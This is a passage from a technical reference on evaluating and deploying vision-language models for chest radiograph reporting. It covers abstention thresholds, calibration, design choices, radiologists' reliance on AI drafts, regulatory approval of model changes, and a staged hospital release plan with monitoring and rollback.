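DSE measures how consistent a model's answers are, and a model can repeat the same mistake 15 times. GPT-4.1's answers to 31 of the abnormality questions were consistent enough to pass the strict filter, but 28 of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy on the abnormality questions was lower after filtering than before.

The way a VLM processes images helps explain this. In the usual design, the vision encoder produces the same image tokens on every run, and randomness enters only when the backbone samples the words of its answer. If the encoder has lost the edge of a small pneumothorax, that detail is missing from all 15 runs. A backbone that relies on the patient's history will also give consistent answers, because the history is the same on every run. For the invented patient, fever and a raised white cell count could produce "pneumonia" 15 times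 out of 15.

Asking a different model can expose some of these errors, but models trained on similar data can share them, as the voting results in HalluCXR showed. Wienholt and colleagues also doubt that comparing models or adding clinical context would remove the problem, and they recommend that a radiologist verify any answer before anyone acts on it. Running the question again without the image, or with another patient's image, tests whether the consistent answer depends on the image, which repeating the same question with the same image can't do.

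With GPT-4o, each question cost about $0.72, mostly for the 210 comparisons between answers, and took about six seconds with the calls running in parallel. At that price, asking one question about each of 100,000 examinations a year would cost about $72,000.

### Setting the point at which the system abstains

The right threshold for abstention depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer brings a benefit *B*, a wrong one does harm *H*, and passing the case to a radiologist counts as zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth giving when

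*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, as in RadLE 2.0's scoring of full-confidence answers. It rises to 80% if the harm is four times the benefit, and to 95% if it is nineteen times the benefit. A missed pneumothorax therefore calls for a higher threshold than a missed old rib fracture.

This works only if the confidence is calibrated. In the invented example of 100 answers, an 80% threshold would let through the 60 answers with a stated confidence of 95%, and 18 of those would be wrong. If a hospital first replaced each stated confidence with the accuracy measured for its bin, no answer would exceed 70%, so the system would abstain on all of them. The hospital would learn that the system isn't ready for this task.

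When a system can abstain, the cases it answers are usually easier than the ones it leaves to radiologists, so testers should compare its accuracy with the radiologists' accuracy on the same answered cases. Suppose a system answers 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 95% of them right, while radiologists would get 98% of those right and 90% of the other 400. The system would make 30 errors and the radiologists would make 40 on the remaining cases, for a total of 70, compared with 52 if radiologists read all 1,000. Using the system would therefore add 18 errors, even though its 95% accuracy on the cases it answers is higher than the radiologists' 94.8% accuracy on all cases.

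Abstention can also affect some patients more than others, and an average calibration figure can hide differences between groups. Suppose a system states 80% confidence for 1,000 patients and is right for 800 of them, so its overall calibration is perfect. If it is right for 85% of the 800 patients who could stand for the radiograph and 60% of the 200 imaged at the bedside with a portable machine, it is overconfident by 20 points for the sicker group. Testers should report accuracy, calibration and abstention separately by age, sex, ethnic group and type of X-ray machine. With 200 patients in a group, an accuracy of 60% has a 95% interval of about 7 points either way, which is narrow enough to detect a gap of 20 points but not one of 5.

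## Choosing a design and supervising it in use

A hospital that has run these tests knows how well the VLM reads images, how easily wrong text misleads it and how far to trust its stated confidence. It still has to decide whether the VLM should replace the text-only system, work inside it or not be used at all. It also has to plan for errors the tests didn't reveal, because a department that takes 200 radiographs a day will soon send the system cases unlike any in a test set.

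### Four designs compared

The hospital can choose among the three designs described at the start of this reference and a fourth, in which the VLM can call specialist image programs while it works.

| Design | Evidence in its favour | Errors it passes on | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report to a text backbone | Most models in VALID did better with readable reports, even when they had the scans | Whatever the report omits or gets wrong | The report, beside the image |
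| Specialist image model to a text backbone | Two encoders scored about 15 points higher on children's radiographs as classifiers than inside VLMs | Misreadings, findings outside the fixed list, and details the text backbone adds | The list of findings and scores |
| VLM that calls specialist tools | One agent scored about 7 points higher than its own backbone | Tool errors, badly chosen tools and ignored results | The record of calls and results |
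| VLM alone | The most accurate general model in RadLE 2.0 almost matched radiologists | Misread, ignored or invented images | The answer and the image |

The first design has the strongest evidence, but the doctor has to wait for a radiologist. The other three are for hospitals where that wait is too long, or where the radiologist wants to start from a draft.

### Sending a detector's findings to a language model

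The second design gives a person a list to check, but the language model can still spoil it. Niraula and Stubblefield (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Translate Machine Results to Human Results*, combined a detector, which draws a box around each of 14 kinds of abnormality on a chest radiograph, with GPT-3.5, which turned the detector's output into a report. To compare these reports with clinicians' reports, they converted each into a row of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity,

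similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the two rows point in the same direction. The average was 0.88, which they describe as strong agreement.

That number guarantees little, as their own example shows. The radiologist reported a moderate effusion on the left, but the generated report put it in the "right middle lung field". Niraula and Stubblefield attribute the wrong side to the way the software handled image orientation. The wrong height came from a rule that divided the picture into upper, middle and lower thirds and used the centre of the box, although effusions collect at the base of the lung. GPT-3.5, a text-only model that could not read images, also wrote that the effusion was well defined on both the frontal and side views.

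In a second phase, 47 people from nursing, computing and engineering backgrounds rated reports written by GPT-4, which did receive the images. They gave the reports 4.88 out of 5 for clarity. None of the raters took part as a radiologist, so the score is weak evidence of accuracy.

Ordinary software can prevent much of this. The program that prepares the detector's output can use an outline of the lungs to work out each finding's side and lung zone, and a second program can reject any finding in the answer that isn't on the detector's list.

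A correct label can still lead to poor advice. In *DL3M* (Hasan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier sorted endoscopy pictures into eight classes and passed the predicted class to language models, which answered questions about causes, symptoms, treatment and follow-up. The researchers screened 32 language models and chose the best 11 for a final test that required them to justify their answers. Better classification led to better explanations, but no model's answers consistently matched the experts' across different prompts, and even the best models' reasoning changed with the wording.

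A language model given only the classifier's label fills in details typical of that disease. If the label is wrong, the explanation will be just as fluent and will justify the wrong disease. A hospital that chooses this design should give the language model the classifier's scores for the alternatives as well as its first choice. It should also test the language model with deliberately wrong labels to see whether its output ever flags a mismatch with the patient's history.

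### Letting the VLM call specialist tools

In a tool-using design, the VLM decides which programs to run and combines their results. *MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one for chest radiographs, in which GPT-4o can call existing programs that classify findings, outline organs, locate a named finding or draft a report. On 2,500 questions based on published teaching cases, the agent answered 63.1% correctly, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o alone. With that many questions, the gap is hard to explain by chance, but the agent still got more than a third of them wrong.

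The main benefit for a supervisor is the record of calls. For the invented patient, it might show that the classifier scored consolidation at 0.35, that the locating program found nothing at the right base, and that the VLM diagnosed pneumonia anyway. A doctor could see at once that the diagnosis contradicts the tools' results.

A record of tool results that agrees with the answer does not prove that the answer depended on those results, any more than a heatmap does. Testers can check with a variant of the image swap in which they keep the radiograph, replace one tool's result with the opposite result, and count how often the answer changes to match. If it never does, the system is not using that tool's result, and if it always does, the system has no protection against the tool's mistakes and the VLM adds only wording. Each tool should be tested separately, since an agent's answers might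 depend on the classifier but not on the program that locates findings.

Tools also don't make up for a VLM's weak perception if it has to do some of the image reading itself, as the agents in *ABRA* did. Tools trained on the same public collections may share label errors, so agreement between them isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

### Prompting and training for visual evidence

Some developers try to make a VLM's answers depend more on the image without adding a separate reading step. The easiest way is to add evidence to the prompt. Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (*Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, 2026) did this with a small VLM and left its weights unchanged. Their prompt included measurements of brightness and texture, a summary of where a separate classifier's heatmap was concentrated, and medical terms found in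 the radiology report. It also required the VLM to state its evidence, uncertainty and limitations.

The paper's abstract reports that invented keywords fell from 1.14 to 0.25 per case. The detailed results give a different picture of the cause:

| What the model received | Invented keywords per case |
|---|---|
| Image | 1.14 |
| Image and brightness and texture measurements | 1.11 |
| Image and heatmap summary | 1.01 |
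| Image, measurements and heatmap summary | 0.60 |
| Image and report text | 0.25 |
| All of these | 0.28 |

The measurements and heatmap summary together nearly halved fabrications, which is useful if the result holds elsewhere. But the fall to 0.25 came from giving the model the report, and adding the measurements and heatmap summary to the report brought no further gain. A hospital without a report should therefore expect 0.60 at best.

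The uncertainty values are also less reassuring than they sound, because the model gave practically the same value for every case before it received the extra evidence. Across 50 cases, these values averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.00. The extra evidence also made the model less likely to state its limitations, which it did in 100% of cases before and 80% after.

Changing how a model is trained alters it more deeply than prompting does. In *RadSight*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) first tested medical VLMs on progressively easier tasks. When a model's report missed an abnormality, they asked it directly whether the disease was present, and then asked only about basic features such as the lesion's position and size. The models kept failing, which suggests that their main weakness is perception rather than report writing. The researchers therefore trained RadSight to recognise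 these basic features first, then to diagnose, and finally to write reports. Trained on 8.37 million examples, it outscored existing models on all six kinds of task in the researchers' own benchmark of 1.13 million samples.

RadSight's advantage on that benchmark probably overstates its advantage in a hospital. The same process produced the training examples and the test, and much of it used a language model to extract details from written reports, so both lack whatever the radiologists left out. RadSight also improved on public benchmarks, which is better evidence.

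Reinforcement learning offers a more direct method because developers can reward an answer only when it comes with the right region of the image. This reward is reliable only if the regions are accurate, and many of the boxes in the swap audit were not. A model could also learn to draw an acceptable box after choosing its answer from the text. After any kind of training, developers have to run the swap test and count missed findings on ordinary images, where Gurram's trained model at first failed.

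### Choosing for a particular hospital

A hospital that gets radiology reports in time has little reason to stop giving them to the language model. It can add a VLM as a second reader and send any disagreements between the VLM and the reports to the radiologist. For this use, a low false-alarm rate matters more than high overall accuracy.

A hospital that needs answers before the radiology report arrives should start with a specialist classifier if its questions concern a short list of findings, such as pneumothorax and effusion. A classifier has an adjustable threshold and a fixed output that software can check, and it cannot fabricate text. However, it does not detect findings outside its list. If those findings matter, a VLM can look for them, as long as its results are shown separately from the classifier's and a person checks them.

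A VLM alone is hardest to justify when no one supervises its answers. It makes more sense for writing drafts, where a radiologist sees the image before anyone acts. How safe that is depends on what the radiologist does with the draft.

### Radiologists working with drafts

The largest recent evaluation is of First Read, an AI system from Aidoc that reads medical images directly and drafts full reports. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), Aidoc released the results itself on November 30 and calls the study preliminary. The study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialist radiologists graded each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which reports had involved First Read.

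| | With First Read | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% | 2.5 points |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% | 2.0 points |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% | 2.3 points |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% | 1.5 points |

Aidoc describes the drops in discrepancies as 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays. That is 20 fewer per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports, which would still be a substantial benefit. If the cases split evenly into four groups of 5,000, the 95% interval for the chest X-ray difference would run from about 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

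Differences between the cases are a more serious concern. Radiologists may have chosen to use First Read on easier images, and the comparison reports may have come from other radiologists or an earlier period. Either could account for part of the gap. Randomly assigning cases would settle this. Aidoc, which makes the product, also has an interest in the result. Before relying on these figures, a buyer should ask Aidoc for the full report and ask who paid for the study, how cases were selected for each group, and how many discrepancies were missed findings and how many were invented ones.

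Companies also report large gains in speed. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, said that drafts made reporting about 20% more efficient for CT and 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports (interview by Hall, 2026, in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*).

A hospital group's evaluation of its own drafting model found a smaller gain. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, measured an average of 160 seconds per radiograph with drafts and 189 without, a saving of 15.5%. Reviewers checked 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. Time saved is ambiguous evidence about safety, because a radiologist may be faster from typing less or from examining the image less. Distinguishing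 the two requires an accuracy check on the same cases.

### What a wrong draft does to the reader

Average results don't show what happens when the AI is wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) examined those cases separately in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they received results that they believed came from an AI program, but the researchers had made 12 of these wrong: eight false alarms and four missed abnormalities.

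| On the cases with wrong AI results | No AI | Wrong AI result shown | Correct readings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist misses the abnormality | 2.7% | 33.0% | 31% |
| Radiologist raises a false alarm | 51.4% | 86.0% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. Radiologists were right on 97.3% of the missed-abnormality cases without AI and on 67.0% when shown the AI's wrong result. They therefore lost about 31% of their correct readings.

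The radiologists therefore caught the AI's omissions more often than its false alarms, overruling about two thirds of the omissions but only 14% of the false alarms. This comparison needs caution because the false-alarm cases were hard, with radiologists recommending a CT about half the time even without AI, and because sending a doubtful case for CT is the cautious choice. The omission rate also comes from only four radiographs.

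A written draft may reverse the pattern. The radiologist can check a fabricated consolidation by looking at the place the draft names, but can catch an omission only by searching the whole image as if there were no draft. Bernstein and colleagues tested yes-or-no results, not drafts, so this remains a hypothesis that a hospital should test before release. If 100 drafts contained 8 fabrications and 12 omissions, and review removed 90% of the fabrications and 60% of the omissions, the signed reports would contain about one fabrication and five omissions.

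Two changes in presentation reduced radiologists' errors, though not to the level without AI. When the program also outlined the suspicious area, radiologists missed 20.7% of the abnormalities that the AI had missed, down from 33.0%. When they believed that nobody would keep the AI's result on file, false alarms fell from 86.0% to 80.5%.

AI can make some readings worse while improving others. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* tested how a range of health professionals read emergency head CT scans with a tool that detects abnormalities. With the tool, readers became significantly worse at correctly ruling out strokes caused by a blocked vessel. A hospital should therefore measure the tool's effect on readers separately for each finding.

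A hospital also can't solve the problem with a fixed rule about whose reading to accept when a program and a radiologist disagree. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes 17 months of routine use of a program that checks CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. The program and the radiologists disagreed on 2% of scans, and the program was right in 23% of those. In 10,000 scans, the program would be right in 46 of 200 disagreements. Radiologists would have introduced about 150 errors by always deferring to the program, and left 46 of their own uncorrected by never deferring.

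### Changing the model inside an approved device

Replacing the backbone also has legal consequences for a regulated product. In the United States, it can also make previously unregulated software a regulated medical device. Federal law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. A text-only system that qualified for the exemption loses it when its new backbone reads the radiograph.

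If the system is already a cleared device, its manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to the intended use. Since 2022, the law has allowed an exception called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

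- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes combined.

Changes made under a plan have to keep the device within its intended use. A plan can cover retraining a chest radiograph model on images from a new brand of X-ray machine. It almost certainly cannot cover replacing a backbone that reads reports with one that reads images, because the device would take a new kind of input and perform a new task. A plan could in principle cover moving from one version of a VLM to the next if the manufacturer had set the tests and pass marks in advance, but a new general-purpose model can differ from its predecessor in ways the plan does not list.

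Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer needs its notified body, the independent organisation that certified the device, to approve changes that could affect safety, performance or conditions of use. Older devices still on the market under certificates from the previous rules face a stricter test. They lose that transitional right if the manufacturer makes a "significant change" to the design or intended purpose. European guidance counts a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant, and a new VLM backbone would be both.

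The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance do not count, which resembles the American plan. The Act also treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, so a hospital that swapped the backbone itself could take on the manufacturer's duties.

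These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year. A project that starts now will probably still be running when the duties take effect, so its records should meet them from the start.

### Clearances in December 2026

Aidoc's First Read was still investigational at the end of November 2026 and not cleared for routine sale in the United States. In June, Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had given First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation for analysing chest radiographs and drafting report text. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reported that the drafts would cover more than 100 findings. A designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but it doesn't establish that a product is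 safe or effective.

Imaging Technology News (2026) reported in January that the FDA had cleared a tool that uses Aidoc's foundation model (a large model trained for many tasks) to triage CT scans of the body, while automated report drafting was still in development. The triage tool flags scans for a radiologist to read sooner but doesn't write findings, so its clearance is not evidence about the quality of generated reports.

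First Read's status does not show whether the FDA has cleared another company's image-reading generative model. If a supplier claims clearance, the buyer should ask for the FDA's reference number and read the authorised use, because "uses a cleared AI model" may mean that the FDA cleared only the flagging function.

### A worked release plan

The following plan is for a hospital that takes 200 chest radiographs a day and wants a VLM to draft reports for its radiologists. The numbers are illustrative, and each hospital should set its own using its baseline error rates and the harm errors would cause.

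Before testing starts, the hospital fixes the exact model version, prompt and image settings. *From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026) lists version management among the controls that generative clinical AI needs, along with human verification and limits on what the system may write into the record. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the contract should guarantee notice before any change, because an unannounced update would make the test results obsolete.

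| Stage | What happens | Illustrative condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running, 8 weeks | The VLM drafts every report but nobody treating patients sees the drafts. The old system stays in use. | At least 100 confirmed pneumothoraxes, of which the VLM found 90% and no fewer than the old system did from the same information |
| Reader test, 2 weeks | Radiologists review archived cases with planted errors in the drafts. | Reviewers remove 90% of fabrications and 90% of omissions |
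| Supervised use, 12 weeks | Radiologists on weekday shifts see the drafts. The old system runs silently. | No more serious errors in signed reports than before |
| Wider use | Drafts appear on all shifts. | Monitoring continues |

Silent running covers about 11,200 radiographs. If 1% show a pneumothorax, that gives 112 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a 95% interval of roughly 6 points either way. Findings half as common would need twice as long for the same precision. During this stage, radiologists write their reports without seeing a draft. The hospital should keep these reports as a baseline because they are the last fully independent ones it will have.

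Silent running can't measure how drafts influence people, so the reader test follows. It uses archived cases so that no planted error can reach a patient. If radiologists catch fabrications but miss omissions, the hospital can require them to complete a short checklist of dangerous findings before they sign a report.

In supervised use, a radiologist checks every draft. For some cases the software also hides the draft until the radiologist has recorded a reading of the image:

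- any case where the old and new systems disagree about an urgent finding, or where one of them reports such a finding with low confidence;
- any case where the VLM's findings change when the software removes the indication and earlier reports;
- any case that fails an input check or where the VLM abstains;
- a random 5% of the rest, or about 10 a day.

The random cases show how often radiologists change a correct reading to match a wrong draft. They also keep radiologists in the habit of reading without a draft.

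Every disagreement between a draft and the signed report goes into a log with the model version, the type of error (fabrication, omission, wrong side or wrong severity), a second radiologist's verdict on which was right, and any effect on the patient's care. Kottler, interviewed by Hall, describes a way to do this on a large scale, in which a language model compares the AI's output with the final report and radiologists then check a sample of both the agreements and the disagreements.

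The agreements need checking because a radiologist who accepts a wrong draft creates one. Suppose that in a month of 6,000 reports, the draft and the signed report agree in 5,400 and disagree in 600. Radiologists find a serious draft error in 2 of 200 sampled agreements and 60 of 150 sampled disagreements. The estimated number of serious errors is

5,400 × (2 ÷ 200) + 600 × (60 ÷ 150) = 54 + 240 = 294.

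The estimated 54 errors are the dangerous ones because they are already in signed reports, and a log of disagreements alone would contain none of them. The sample included only two errors, so the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 190. If the hospital has time for more checking, it should enlarge this sample first.

An automatic alert can catch some misses sooner. In *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023), software triggered a review when an AI program had flagged a CT scan, the radiologist's report was negative and nobody had opened the AI's result. More than 111,000 scans led to 46 reviews, 26 of which revealed a missed diagnosis. Such a rule is practical because it triggers few reviews and a large share of them find a miss. It can't detect what both the radiologist and the program missed, and it doesn't check for invented findings.

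The hospital also decides in advance when it will go back to the old system. Any one of these events is enough in this plan:

- a description of an image that the VLM never received gets into a signed report;
- a patient comes to harm from an error in a draft that the old system would have avoided;
- the supplier changes the model without notice;
- a second radiologist finds serious errors in 20 or more of the 300 signed reports sampled at random that month.

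The last figure assumes that 4% of signed reports had a serious error before the change, or 12 in a sample of 300. If the rate stays at 4%, chance alone would produce 20 or more such reports in about 2% of months. If the rate doubles to 8%, the audit would raise the alarm in about 83% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is still roughly one in five, so the hospital should treat reversing the change as a routine precaution and investigate before it blames the VLM.

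The hospital has to be able to switch back to the old system at any hour. The old system needs its licence, its data connections and staff who remember how to use it, and one named person on each shift needs the authority to switch. The hospital should rehearse the switch during supervised use, when few shifts depend on the drafts.
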